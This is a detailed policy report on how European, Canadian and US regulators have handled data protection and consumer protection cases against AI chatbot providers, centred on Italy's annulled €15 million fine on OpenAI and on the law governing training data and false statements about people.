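A chatbot that a French bank offers only through its Italian branch could lead to a local case, but ChatGPT rarely would, because people use much the same service everywhere.

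### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of some paying subscribers' card numbers. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then suspended access to ChatGPT in Italy.

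The bug prompted the order, but the Garante had wider concerns. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for using that data to train models. ChatGPT made false statements about people. OpenAI required users to be at least 13 but did not check their ages. Because OpenAI had no lead authority, the Garante could use its ordinary power to restrict processing and did not need the exception for urgent cases, which only allows measures lasting up to three months.

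On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. They appear in full, with OpenAI's replies, in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision to fine the company. Seven of the conditions were due by 30 April. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT came back to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had:

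- published a privacy policy covering the training of its models, with links that people could read before registering
- given European users a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion
- given users a form for keeping their conversations out of training
- named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training (whether that basis holds is a question for the next section)
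- added an age gate that refused anyone who gave an age under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed

Some of these changes were weaker than others. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and invited those affected to write in meanwhile. A 12-year-old could pass the age gate by typing an earlier year of birth. In September 2023 OpenAI said it would hire a British company, Yoti, to check ages from identity documents or selfies.

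Another condition required OpenAI to run a publicity campaign, agreed in advance with the Garante, to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could have it deleted. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two national papers on 15 May, the day of the deadline. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected strongly. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages, but the Garante thought these would probably not reach enough people either.

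### The fine of November 2024

The Garante went on investigating after ChatGPT's return. It sent more questions in October 2023, opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, heard OpenAI in April and adopted its decision on 2 November. The fine was €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and had three parts:

| Infringement found by the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of having chosen a legal basis before training began, poor information for the public, and no age checks | €9 million |
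| Failure to carry out the publicity campaign as ordered | €5.68 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach | €320,000 |

Well over a third of the total fine was therefore for mishandling the publicity rather than for anything ChatGPT did. The breach added little to it because only 440 Italian users had potentially been affected. OpenAI had reported the breach, but to an authority that had no power over the company at the time. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet.

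By then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, so the Garante sent the DPC the matters it considered to be continuing, including ChatGPT's false statements about people. It kept the infringements it considered finished, and the outcome of the appeal depended on whether it was entitled to keep them.

### How the dates undid the fine

OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and the appeal automatically suspended the new campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled the entire decision on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

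| Date | Event | Who could take a final decision, on the court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Each national authority, for its own country |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary | Each national authority |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order | Each national authority |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings | Each national authority |
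| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment | Ireland, including for cases already open |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI | Ireland |

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains an EU establishment during a case. The court treated a non-binding 2019 EDPB opinion as authoritative. According to the opinion, open cases move to the new lead authority, and only a final decision fixes an authority's competence. The Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully, but it made its final decision about eight and a half months too late.

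The Garante argued that it lost competence only over continuing infringements and kept it over those OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024. The EDPB had written that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which the court took as a description of the usual case that did not exclude others. The court added that an authority's competence should not depend on whether an infringement is over, because a judge would then have to examine the substance of a case to decide who could bring it, and one company could face several authorities over the same conduct. It noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

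On this reasoning, the Garante would have had to finish the case by 14 February 2024 to keep it. That was 19 days after it opened formal proceedings, and OpenAI did not file its written defence until March. To finish in time, the Garante would have had to open proceedings months earlier, when it was negotiating changes and asking questions.

OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary six days before the emergency order, so it can't have been responding to the ban. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

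The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had committed the infringements the Garante alleged. It left the other nine grounds undecided, including those on training, transparency, age checks and the size of the fine.

### Whether anyone can still decide the case

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish authority will now deal with the alleged infringements. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority gets its competence from the company's establishment, and that OpenAI's conduct around the launch ended before OpenAI had an establishment. If they are right, the judgment took the case away from the Italian authority without giving it to another.

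The court evidently expected the proceedings to continue in Dublin, since the EDPB opinion provides for that. But an Italian court cannot give powers to an Irish authority, and OpenAI could raise the same doubt in Dublin. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point. Their objection is strongest for the data breach, because the 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary existed.

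It is unclear whether Italy appealed. On 4 June, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, but that is only weak evidence that no appeal followed.

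It is also unclear what Ireland's Data Protection Commission has done with the file. It announced no inquiry into OpenAI in the year after the Garante sent it the complaint about false statements, and the three new inquiries it lists for 2025 concern a children's hospital, TikTok and X. It may have questioned OpenAI without opening a formal inquiry, as it often does with large companies.

No other country has issued a decision on ChatGPT's launch. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany took up the matter in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force that April. The task force's May 2024 report gave only preliminary views, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

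### Ireland's results without fines

The DPC has affected training more than its lack of fines suggests. In June 2024, after talks with the DPC, Meta paused a plan to train language models on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC then asked the EDPB how data protection law applies to AI models, and the board adopted an opinion that December. Meta began training in May 2025, almost a year after the pause. By then it had improved its notices and its process for objecting, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum judges that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original plan.

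That description is generous if the aim was to keep people's posts out of training, because Meta did eventually train on them unless the people who wrote them objected. Before the training began, people gained a clearer warning and an easier way to refuse.

X had already started training Grok on EU users' public posts when the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court in August 2024 to stop it. This was the first time a lead authority had used such a power over AI. X undertook to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the undertaking permanent, which ended the case.

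The undertaking did not settle whether X had broken the law. On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced an inquiry into whether X had used public posts lawfully to train Grok and had been open with users about doing so. By the end of the year X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information. This inquiry is separate from the one the DPC opened in 2026 into images made with Grok.

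An Irish fine would not necessarily end a case quickly. A court must confirm each fine before Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can collect it. The DPC imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 and collected €125,000 that year. Nearly all of the amount imposed was on TikTok, which appealed.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante acted against two chatbots besides ChatGPT. One was Replika, a companion app made by the American company Luka. On 2 February 2023, almost two months before its ChatGPT order, the Garante told Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because it was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that, at the time of the order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, although the company said it excluded minors. The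 Garante found that Luka's later age checks were also deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

OpenAI's was not Europe's only data protection fine over generative AI, despite common statements that it was. The Garante also fined Luka over Replika, whose replies come from a language model. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article has "One Fine, Zero Survivors" in its title, but its text makes a narrower claim about the period when companies launched generative AI to the public. Even that claim is doubtful, because the Luka fine was largely for the state of Replika two months after ChatGPT's release. It is safer to say that the OpenAI fine was the only one over the launch of ChatGPT.

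It is not clear whether Luka has paid or challenged its fine. The Rome judgment would help the company only if it had an EU establishment before the Garante's decision of April 2025, because without one, no lead authority could have taken over the case.

On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued an urgent order against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, banning them from processing the data of people in Italy. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The ban was still in force in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively shut out of the Italian market.

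The Garante issued similar orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek. OpenAI changed its product so that it could return to Italy, while the DeepSeek companies denied that the Garante had any authority over them. An emergency order can keep a provider out of a country, but it improves the chatbot only if the provider cares enough about that market to negotiate.

According to Christakis and Monga, a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, none of them as lead authority. Under the Rome court's reasoning, if DeepSeek set up an establishment in an EU country and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending cases would move to that country's authority, which might have no power over what DeepSeek had done before. A provider that expects a fine therefore has a reason to establish itself quickly, and in a country whose regulator it prefers.

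### Italy's method and Ireland's

Speed differed more between temporary measures and final decisions than between the Italian and Irish regulators. The Garante's emergency order led to changes in ChatGPT in 29 days, and the DPC's court application led X to give a permanent undertaking in about a month. The Garante fined OpenAI 19 months after the emergency order, and a court annulled the fine 16 months later. The fine led to no obvious changes to ChatGPT, because OpenAI had already made the main ones in the spring of 2023.

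The Garante obtained notices, forms and an age gate for a model that OpenAI had already trained. These helped people keep their later conversations out of training, but did little about what the model had already learned, which is hard to remove. The DPC reached Meta before training started, when the data was still easy to change, and its agreement covered the whole EU. With X, the DPC acted about three months after training had started. A regulator concerned about training data therefore achieves most by acting before training starts, which it can do only if it knows what a company is planning.

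Neither method has yet produced a binding precedent on training. Meta's pause and X's undertaking ended without any finding on whether the companies had broken the law. The EDPB's opinion gives authorities a common framework but is not a ruling against anyone. The only judgment in the OpenAI case is about competence, and it comes from a single judge at first instance.

A court can clarify the law even when it annuls a fine. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising because the regulator had not properly assessed fault, but it largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR. If the Garante had kept its competence, OpenAI's appeal might have similarly clarified how the GDPR applies to training, whether or not the court upheld the €15 million fine.

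The Garante could not simply repeat its 2023 ban today, because OpenAI now has a lead authority. An Italian emergency order would have to meet the test for urgency and would expire within three months unless the EDPB supported a longer measure. The Garante keeps its full powers over providers with no EU establishment, but these companies may have the least to lose by ignoring it.

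## Judging training data and false statements under data protection law

The Rome court annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The fullest European guidance on judging such cases is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the Irish authority's request. National authorities should take the "utmost account" of the opinion, although it is not a ruling on any particular company. Four Canadian privacy authorities published more detailed findings in a joint report on ChatGPT on 6 May 2026.

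### Whether a model contains personal data

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, with no entry for each person, so a provider can argue that it holds no personal data and that data protection law therefore stops applying to it once training ends. When Ireland asked the EDPB about this, national authorities had no common position.

The EDPB rejected the argument that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and appear in its output by accident, or someone can extract it. This information counts as personal data even if only a machine can read it or the model has inferred it wrongly. A model designed to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

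Any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model is insignificant, and the likelihood that such data appears in a reply, whether or not the user was looking for it, is also insignificant. The authority considers every method that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The test applies to each person in the training data, so a model that readily reveals one person's phone number fails even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

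A model that only a company's employees can use may pass the test more easily than one open to the public. A filter on replies helps with the second part of the test but may not help with the first, because someone with a copy of the model can examine it without the filter.

The provider has to support its claim with documents. These can cover how it chose its sources, what personal data it removed, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. The authority should also look at tests against known attacks, including attempts to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing a test is evidence that the model resists only the attacks tested. If the documents do not support the claim, the authority may find that the provider breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

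Most general-purpose chatbots would probably fail, because they can name living politicians and describe their careers without searching the web, and that information came from training data about those people.

### Legitimate interest as a ground for scraping

If the law applies, the provider needs a legal ground for using the data. It cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so OpenAI and others rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts that this ground can cover training, provided that the company passes three steps:

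1. **It has a legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. **It needs the data.** The processing must serve the interest, and no less intrusive method may be available. The authority looks closely at how much personal data the company uses.
3. **People's interests and rights do not override its own.** The authority weighs the effects on people and what they could reasonably expect.

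The last step is the hardest to predict. What people can expect depends on whether the information was public, which site it came from, that site's privacy settings, and whether they know it is online. Someone who blogs under their own name is in a different position from someone whose neighbour named them in a forum argument.

A company can improve its chances of passing the test with safeguards that go beyond its existing legal duties. It can skip websites whose operators object to scraping, leave out sources on sensitive subjects, replace real names with invented ones, or let people opt out before it collects anything. It can also delay training after collecting the data to give people time to object. The EDPB does not say which combination is enough, so two authorities could apply the same test to the same company and disagree.

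One German court has accepted the argument, at least provisionally. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. Meta began the training four days later. Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* reports that the court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms.

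### Sensitive information from websites and chats

A company needs more than a legitimate interest to process the GDPR's "special categories" of data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. It must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, such as having the person's explicit consent or the person having "manifestly" made the information public. A public post about someone else's depression doesn't meet the second exception, because the person with depression did not publish it.

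The EDPB left special categories of personal data, or sensitive data, out of its analysis but pointed to a strict judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Under that judgment, when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that moment, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Taken literally, the judgment would make almost any large scrape of the web unlawful.

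Authorities have been more definite about what users type into chatbots. On 17 November 2026 the Belgian data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), published an order against an app for creating personalised chatbots, which had trained its model on users' conversations. *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD* does not name the app. The authority accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for training on ordinary conversations, because the company needed them to make replies more coherent, users could expect this use, and the company had safeguards. It required explicit consent for training on sensitive conversations, and the company did not have it. The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply, after which it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches it has not corrected. The parties have 30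 days to appeal.

A company can ask every user for explicit consent, or try to remove sensitive messages before training. Sensitive messages can be hard to identify, because a filter that recognises "I have diabetes" may miss "my sugar was 15 again this morning".

In Germany, the Cologne Regional Court ruled against Snap on 17 September 2026 in a case brought by the vzbv, a federation of consumer organisations. Snap's Snapchat app includes My AI, a chatbot open to users from the age of 13. According to DataAgenda's *Newsbox Datenschutz* (2026), the court upheld the claim in full and held that the rules on sensitive data apply even when users volunteer the information. The vzbv's list of demands, the *Anlage zur Klage gegen Snap Group Limited* (2024), shows that the dispute included the use of My AI conversations for advertising, so the judgment is not a direct ruling on training. But after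 this judgment, a provider can hardly argue that the rules don't apply because it never asked about anyone's health.

### The Canadian findings on ChatGPT

Canadian privacy law generally requires consent and has no broad equivalent of legitimate interest. The federal commissioner enforces one law, and Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta each enforce their own. The federal office began investigating a single complaint about OpenAI in April 2023, and the four authorities opened a joint investigation in May. They interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024.

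The investigation took three years and covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, before the authorities reported. The table summarises the findings in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

| Issue | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Where the authorities differed |
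|---|---|---|
| Appropriate purpose | Developing ChatGPT was a proper purpose, but OpenAI collected too much from websites and licensed sources | No major difference |
| Consent | OpenAI lacked valid consent for scraped data, for training on chats, and for some personal details in replies | Quebec found that OpenAI had not documented notice and consent properly, and that it should not train on chats by default |
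| Openness | OpenAI did not make clear that training data included social media and forums | Quebec made no finding |
| Accuracy | OpenAI had not measured ChatGPT's general accuracy about people and did not warn users well enough | British Columbia's finding covered only replies used in decisions about the person or disclosed to another organisation; Quebec made none |
| Access, correction and deletion | People had no adequate way to do these things | No major difference |
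| Retention | OpenAI had no final policy and no schedule for deleting raw scraped data | Quebec considers this unresolved |
| Accountability | OpenAI released ChatGPT without first dealing with known risks | No major difference |

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from publicly accessible sources. OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbian and Alberta authorities replied that organizations generally need express consent to use sensitive information, or to use information in ways people would not expect. Few people who posted on a forum before 2022 would have expected their posts to be used to train a chatbot.

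The authorities disagreed about what should happen next. The federal commissioner found the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved" on every issue. The commissioner reasoned that OpenAI had built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training, that it had retired the old models, and that the public now knew more about how companies train AI. The last reason is uncomfortable, because it lets a practice become more acceptable once companies have done it for long enough. The commissioner also relied on safeguards in newer models that the authorities had not tested.

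The British Columbia and Alberta regulators considered the matter unresolved. Their laws are more specific about consent, and they found that OpenAI's models rely on scraped data for which it "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent". Filters and notices cannot easily fix the lack of consent, yet the two regulators issued no order and joined the others in monitoring OpenAI's promises. Quebec's regulator considered the issues of purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but not those of consent or retention.

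OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It nevertheless promised to:

- publish and promote a Canadian blog post about its privacy practices, at the same time as the report
- explain its sources of training data more fully within three months
- warn people who use ChatGPT without logging in, also within three months, that it may use their chats for training
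- make exported account data easier to read within six months
- show within six months that it keeps retired datasets out of model development
- test a safeguard for the children and other minor relatives of public figures within six months
- send the authorities quarterly reports until it has done all this

The six-month deadline passed on 6 November 2026. OpenAI's promises fall well short of some of the recommendations. The authorities had asked it to stop collecting training data from sources containing significant personal information, such as social media. They had also asked it to remove from its models what it had collected without consent, or show why it could not. OpenAI still collects and keeps the unfiltered data. The federal commissioner can recommend changes but not order them, which may have made a negotiated result more attractive. In Dufresne (2026), *Statement by the Privacy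 Commissioner of Canada*, the commissioner called for Canada to modernise its privacy laws.

### A false accusation under both laws

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man after ChatGPT produced a false claim that he had murdered two of his children. The reply mixed the invented crime with correct details about his family and home town. An earlier noyb complaint, made in Austria in April 2024 over an incorrect date of birth for a public figure, has since gone to Ireland under the lead authority rule.

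A chatbot might tell a customer that a named plumber went to prison for burglary when he has no criminal record. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose it serves, without delay. Canada's federal law requires information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. Under both laws, the outcome depends largely on what the company uses the data for.

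The Canadian authorities judged accuracy by what OpenAI lets people do with ChatGPT, which includes asking for someone's biography and getting help with decisions about job applicants. They did not judge it by the general purpose OpenAI gave them, which was to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. A plausible falsehood might be good enough for that purpose. The authorities did not demand perfect accuracy, but they thought users should be able to judge how far to trust a reply.

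Users of OpenAI's early models had little to help them judge whether an answer was accurate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes a small grey warning at the bottom of the screen, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when the investigators questioned it. OpenAI had tested the models for false criminal claims about certain people, but had not measured how accurate they were about people in general.

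OpenAI has since reported that several newer models averaged 41% accuracy without web search on a set of questions about people, ranging from 15.5% to 70%. On a different test, which asked for biographies of notable people, GPT-5-Thinking's rate of false statements was 1.0% with web search and 3.7% without. If that rate counts individual claims, a biography containing 30 of them would have about one error without search. The plumber is also not a notable person, so the result is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would falsely attribute a burglary to him.

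A warning that output may be unreliable would probably help OpenAI less in Europe than in Canada. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force wrote in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy duty. A Canadian authority might accept clearer warnings and links to sources even if some falsehoods remained. In British Columbia, the accuracy duty might not cover a reply about the plumber that only a curious neighbour reads, but it could apply if a letting company used the reply to reject him as a tenant. Quebec's duty also depends on the information being used to make a decision about him.

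### Correcting something that has no fixed place

The plumber has rights under both laws, but what he can obtain depends on what the provider is able to do.

| What he wants | EU law | Canadian federal law | What OpenAI says it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see his data | Right of access | Right of access | Export his account data and search training data for verifiable details such as an email address; otherwise, confirm only whether his name appears |
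| A correction | Right to rectification | Right to have inaccurate information amended | Adjust the model, make it search the web first, or block the information |
| Deletion | Right to erasure in certain cases, including unlawful processing | No explicit right, but he can withdraw consent | Block the information in replies and filter it out of future training |

Seeing the training data may not help him, because the burglary may not be in it. A model can combine a real name with details from stories about other people. Even if a false article was the cause, OpenAI cannot find the matching part of the model and delete it. Each passage of training text slightly changes billions of numbers, and each change depends on all the earlier ones. The company keeps no record of how each passage changed the numbers, and told the Canadian authorities that reversing the process is not currently feasible.

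OpenAI may first try further training to correct the error. If that fails, it can put the plumber's name on a blocklist. Software checks users' questions and the model's replies, and stops ChatGPT from discussing him. This blocks accurate information about his business along with the false claim. For public figures, OpenAI can now block a single detail and leave the rest. It can also make the model search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction, but this helps little if there is no reliable page about that person.

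All these methods require OpenAI to confirm that the information is about the person who complained and no one else. The Canadian authorities noted that this will often be impossible, particularly for people with common names. OpenAI gave them no figures on how many requesters it could match. The federal commissioner still accepted the newer measures as an adequate way to seek correction or deletion.

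In Europe, a data protection authority can fine a company and order it to correct or erase data, but someone with a complaint about OpenAI would normally have to wait for Ireland's authority to lead the case. A court may be quicker. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) granted a preliminary injunction on 28 May, five weeks after the hearing, enforceable by a fine or imprisonment. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), courts in Munich and Berlin have both considered when Google's AI search summaries count as its own statements. If they do, Google would find it harder to rely on the protection that search engines have for other people's content.

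### Using a model after unlawful training

An authority can fine a provider that trained a model unlawfully, restrict its processing, or order it to erase the data concerned. If that data cannot be erased separately, the EDPB accepts that the authority may order deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, where proportionate. The authority should consider the harm, the amount of personal data, the cost, and whether retraining would be enough. Neither the Belgian order nor the Canadian findings required a company to delete a model.

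Without such an order, what happens next depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it:

- **The same company uses a model that contains personal data.** The authority decides case by case whether the use is lawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it.
- **Another company uses such a model.** It should have made appropriate checks on where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the checks should be.
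- **The provider has made the model anonymous.** The GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. The authority can still punish the training itself.

A hospital that rents a language model for its appointment chatbot therefore can't assume that the provider trained it lawfully. But the hospital may have little to check, since providers publish few details of their data and European authorities have made few findings about training. A provider that can prove that its model is anonymous avoids most of these problems and keeps the benefit of the unlawful training, though this would be very hard to prove for a general-purpose model.

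### The proposed European rule on AI training

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for training. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission also wanted information to stop counting as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A proposed exception would cover sensitive data that ends up in training material incidentally.

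In April 2026, member states rejected Article 88c in their draft, although the EDPB and its counterpart for EU institutions had supported it provided it included safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). On 21 October the Council, which represents member states, restored the rule as Article 88bis. The Council also kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

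noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the new article as a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That may overstate its effect. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which already contains the balancing test, and that many providers rely on that provision today. A court could therefore still require a company to weigh people's rights, although the company would start from a stronger position. noyb is more persuasive about the safeguards. The Council added references to the right to object and to the duty to take suitable measures, both of which would apply anyway.

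ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that the right to object is also of limited use after training, because nobody can readily extract one person's contribution from the model. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both the training rule and the exception for incidental sensitive data. The exception could matter more to providers, since legitimate interest alone does not override the ban on using sensitive data.

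None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's political groups still held very different positions in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Until the two agree, authorities must keep applying the three-step test to each company separately.

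## Bringing consumer protection cases

Consumer protection law deals with what a company tells its customers and whether its product harms them. Like data protection law, it covers nearly every industry, so an authority can act against a chatbot's provider without first showing that the chatbot is a medical device, a financial adviser or a search engine.

In the United States, the FTC enforces federal consumer law, and each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces a similar state law. Between June and mid-November 2026, eleven states sued OpenAI, mostly under these laws. None of the cases had come to trial by early December, so the states' claims about ChatGPT are still allegations.

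### Deceptive practices and unfair ones

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and there is a separate test for each. To prove deception, the FTC must show that:

1. the company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead
2. it would mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances
3. the point was material, meaning that it affects what consumers choose or do

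Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained materiality in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* with the example of a car. Buyers can manage without knowing how the engine works, but they need to know the full price. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The practice does not have to involve a false statement.

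A 15-year-old might ask a chatbot how to eat less and hide it from her parents. If the provider advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers, an authority can compare the advertisement with the replies and bring a deception case. If the provider made no such claim, the authority has to argue unfairness. It would need evidence that such replies cause serious harm, and that this harm outweighs what other users would lose if the provider added an age check or a stricter filter. It would also have to answer the objection that the girl could have avoided the replies by not asking.

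State laws can go further. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on both the three-part injury test and an older Florida test, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral or unethical. Florida separately bans "unconscionable" practices. These broader terms give a state more arguments, but they make it harder for a company to know in advance what the law requires.

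### Cases about false claims

Most of the finished cases concern what a company said about its AI.

| Company and authority | Claim or omission | What the authority alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector spotted AI writing with 98.3% accuracy | The figure was 53.2% for non-academic writing | None |
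| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its summaries of patients' records had a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | None |
| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | They used AI to invest or advise in ways they described | The descriptions were false or misleading | $400,000 in total |
| DeepSeek (Italy, 2026) | It did not warn users clearly enough about invented answers | The omission could mislead consumers | None |

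A company must have a reasonable basis for any factual claim about performance before it advertises. DoNotPay had neither tested its chatbot against lawyers' work nor hired lawyers to check it, so the FTC did not have to find a customer who had lost in court because of a bad document. The company agreed to pay, to notify past subscribers, and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC brought the case under President Biden and made the order final in February 2025 under President Trump, which suggests that this kind of case has support from both parties.

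The same reasoning could apply to a general chatbot. Florida quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as "a team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI could reply that this is puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no reasonable person takes literally. Workado would find it harder to call its 98.3% figure puffery, because people are more likely to rely on a number. Mufarrige says Workado had trained or adjusted its model to classify only academic writing, although it sold the detector for other kinds of text too.

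Accuracy figures can also be hard to support even when the company believes them. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces denied breaking the law, but in its settlement it agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures it advertises and to tell hospitals about known harmful uses of its products. The hospitals that buy the software are better able to question its figures than a person using a chatbot at home.

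The SEC brings its cases under securities law, which has its own rules against false statements, to protect investors and clients. Delphia said it used AI to analyse its clients' data and predict which companies would do well, although it had not built that capability. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In January 2025 the SEC also settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and had overstated how often it worked without human help. Presto paid no penalty. In all these cases the SEC objected to what a company said about its technology, and none tested who is responsible when a language model gives a customer bad investment advice.

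Italy's case against DeepSeek is the one that deals most directly with the ordinary behaviour of a chatbot. The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened it in June 2025 because it thought DeepSeek was not telling users clearly enough that answers could be invented. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case by accepting commitments to make the warnings clearer and easier to see. The companies behind DeepSeek had denied that Italy's data protection authority had any power over them, but they negotiated with the competition authority, perhaps because a warning is easy to add.

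Warnings of this kind probably prevent some harm, but a user can't tell from them which answers are wrong. For example, someone who has read the warning and then asks about a pension still can't tell whether the exit fee in the chatbot's answer is real.

### Why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

Rytr sold a writing assistant based on a language model. One of its functions could turn a few words of input into a detailed customer review containing information the user had not supplied. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving others the means to deceive shoppers and of acting unfairly by generating large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. The commissioners split three to two, and the order that followed barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service.

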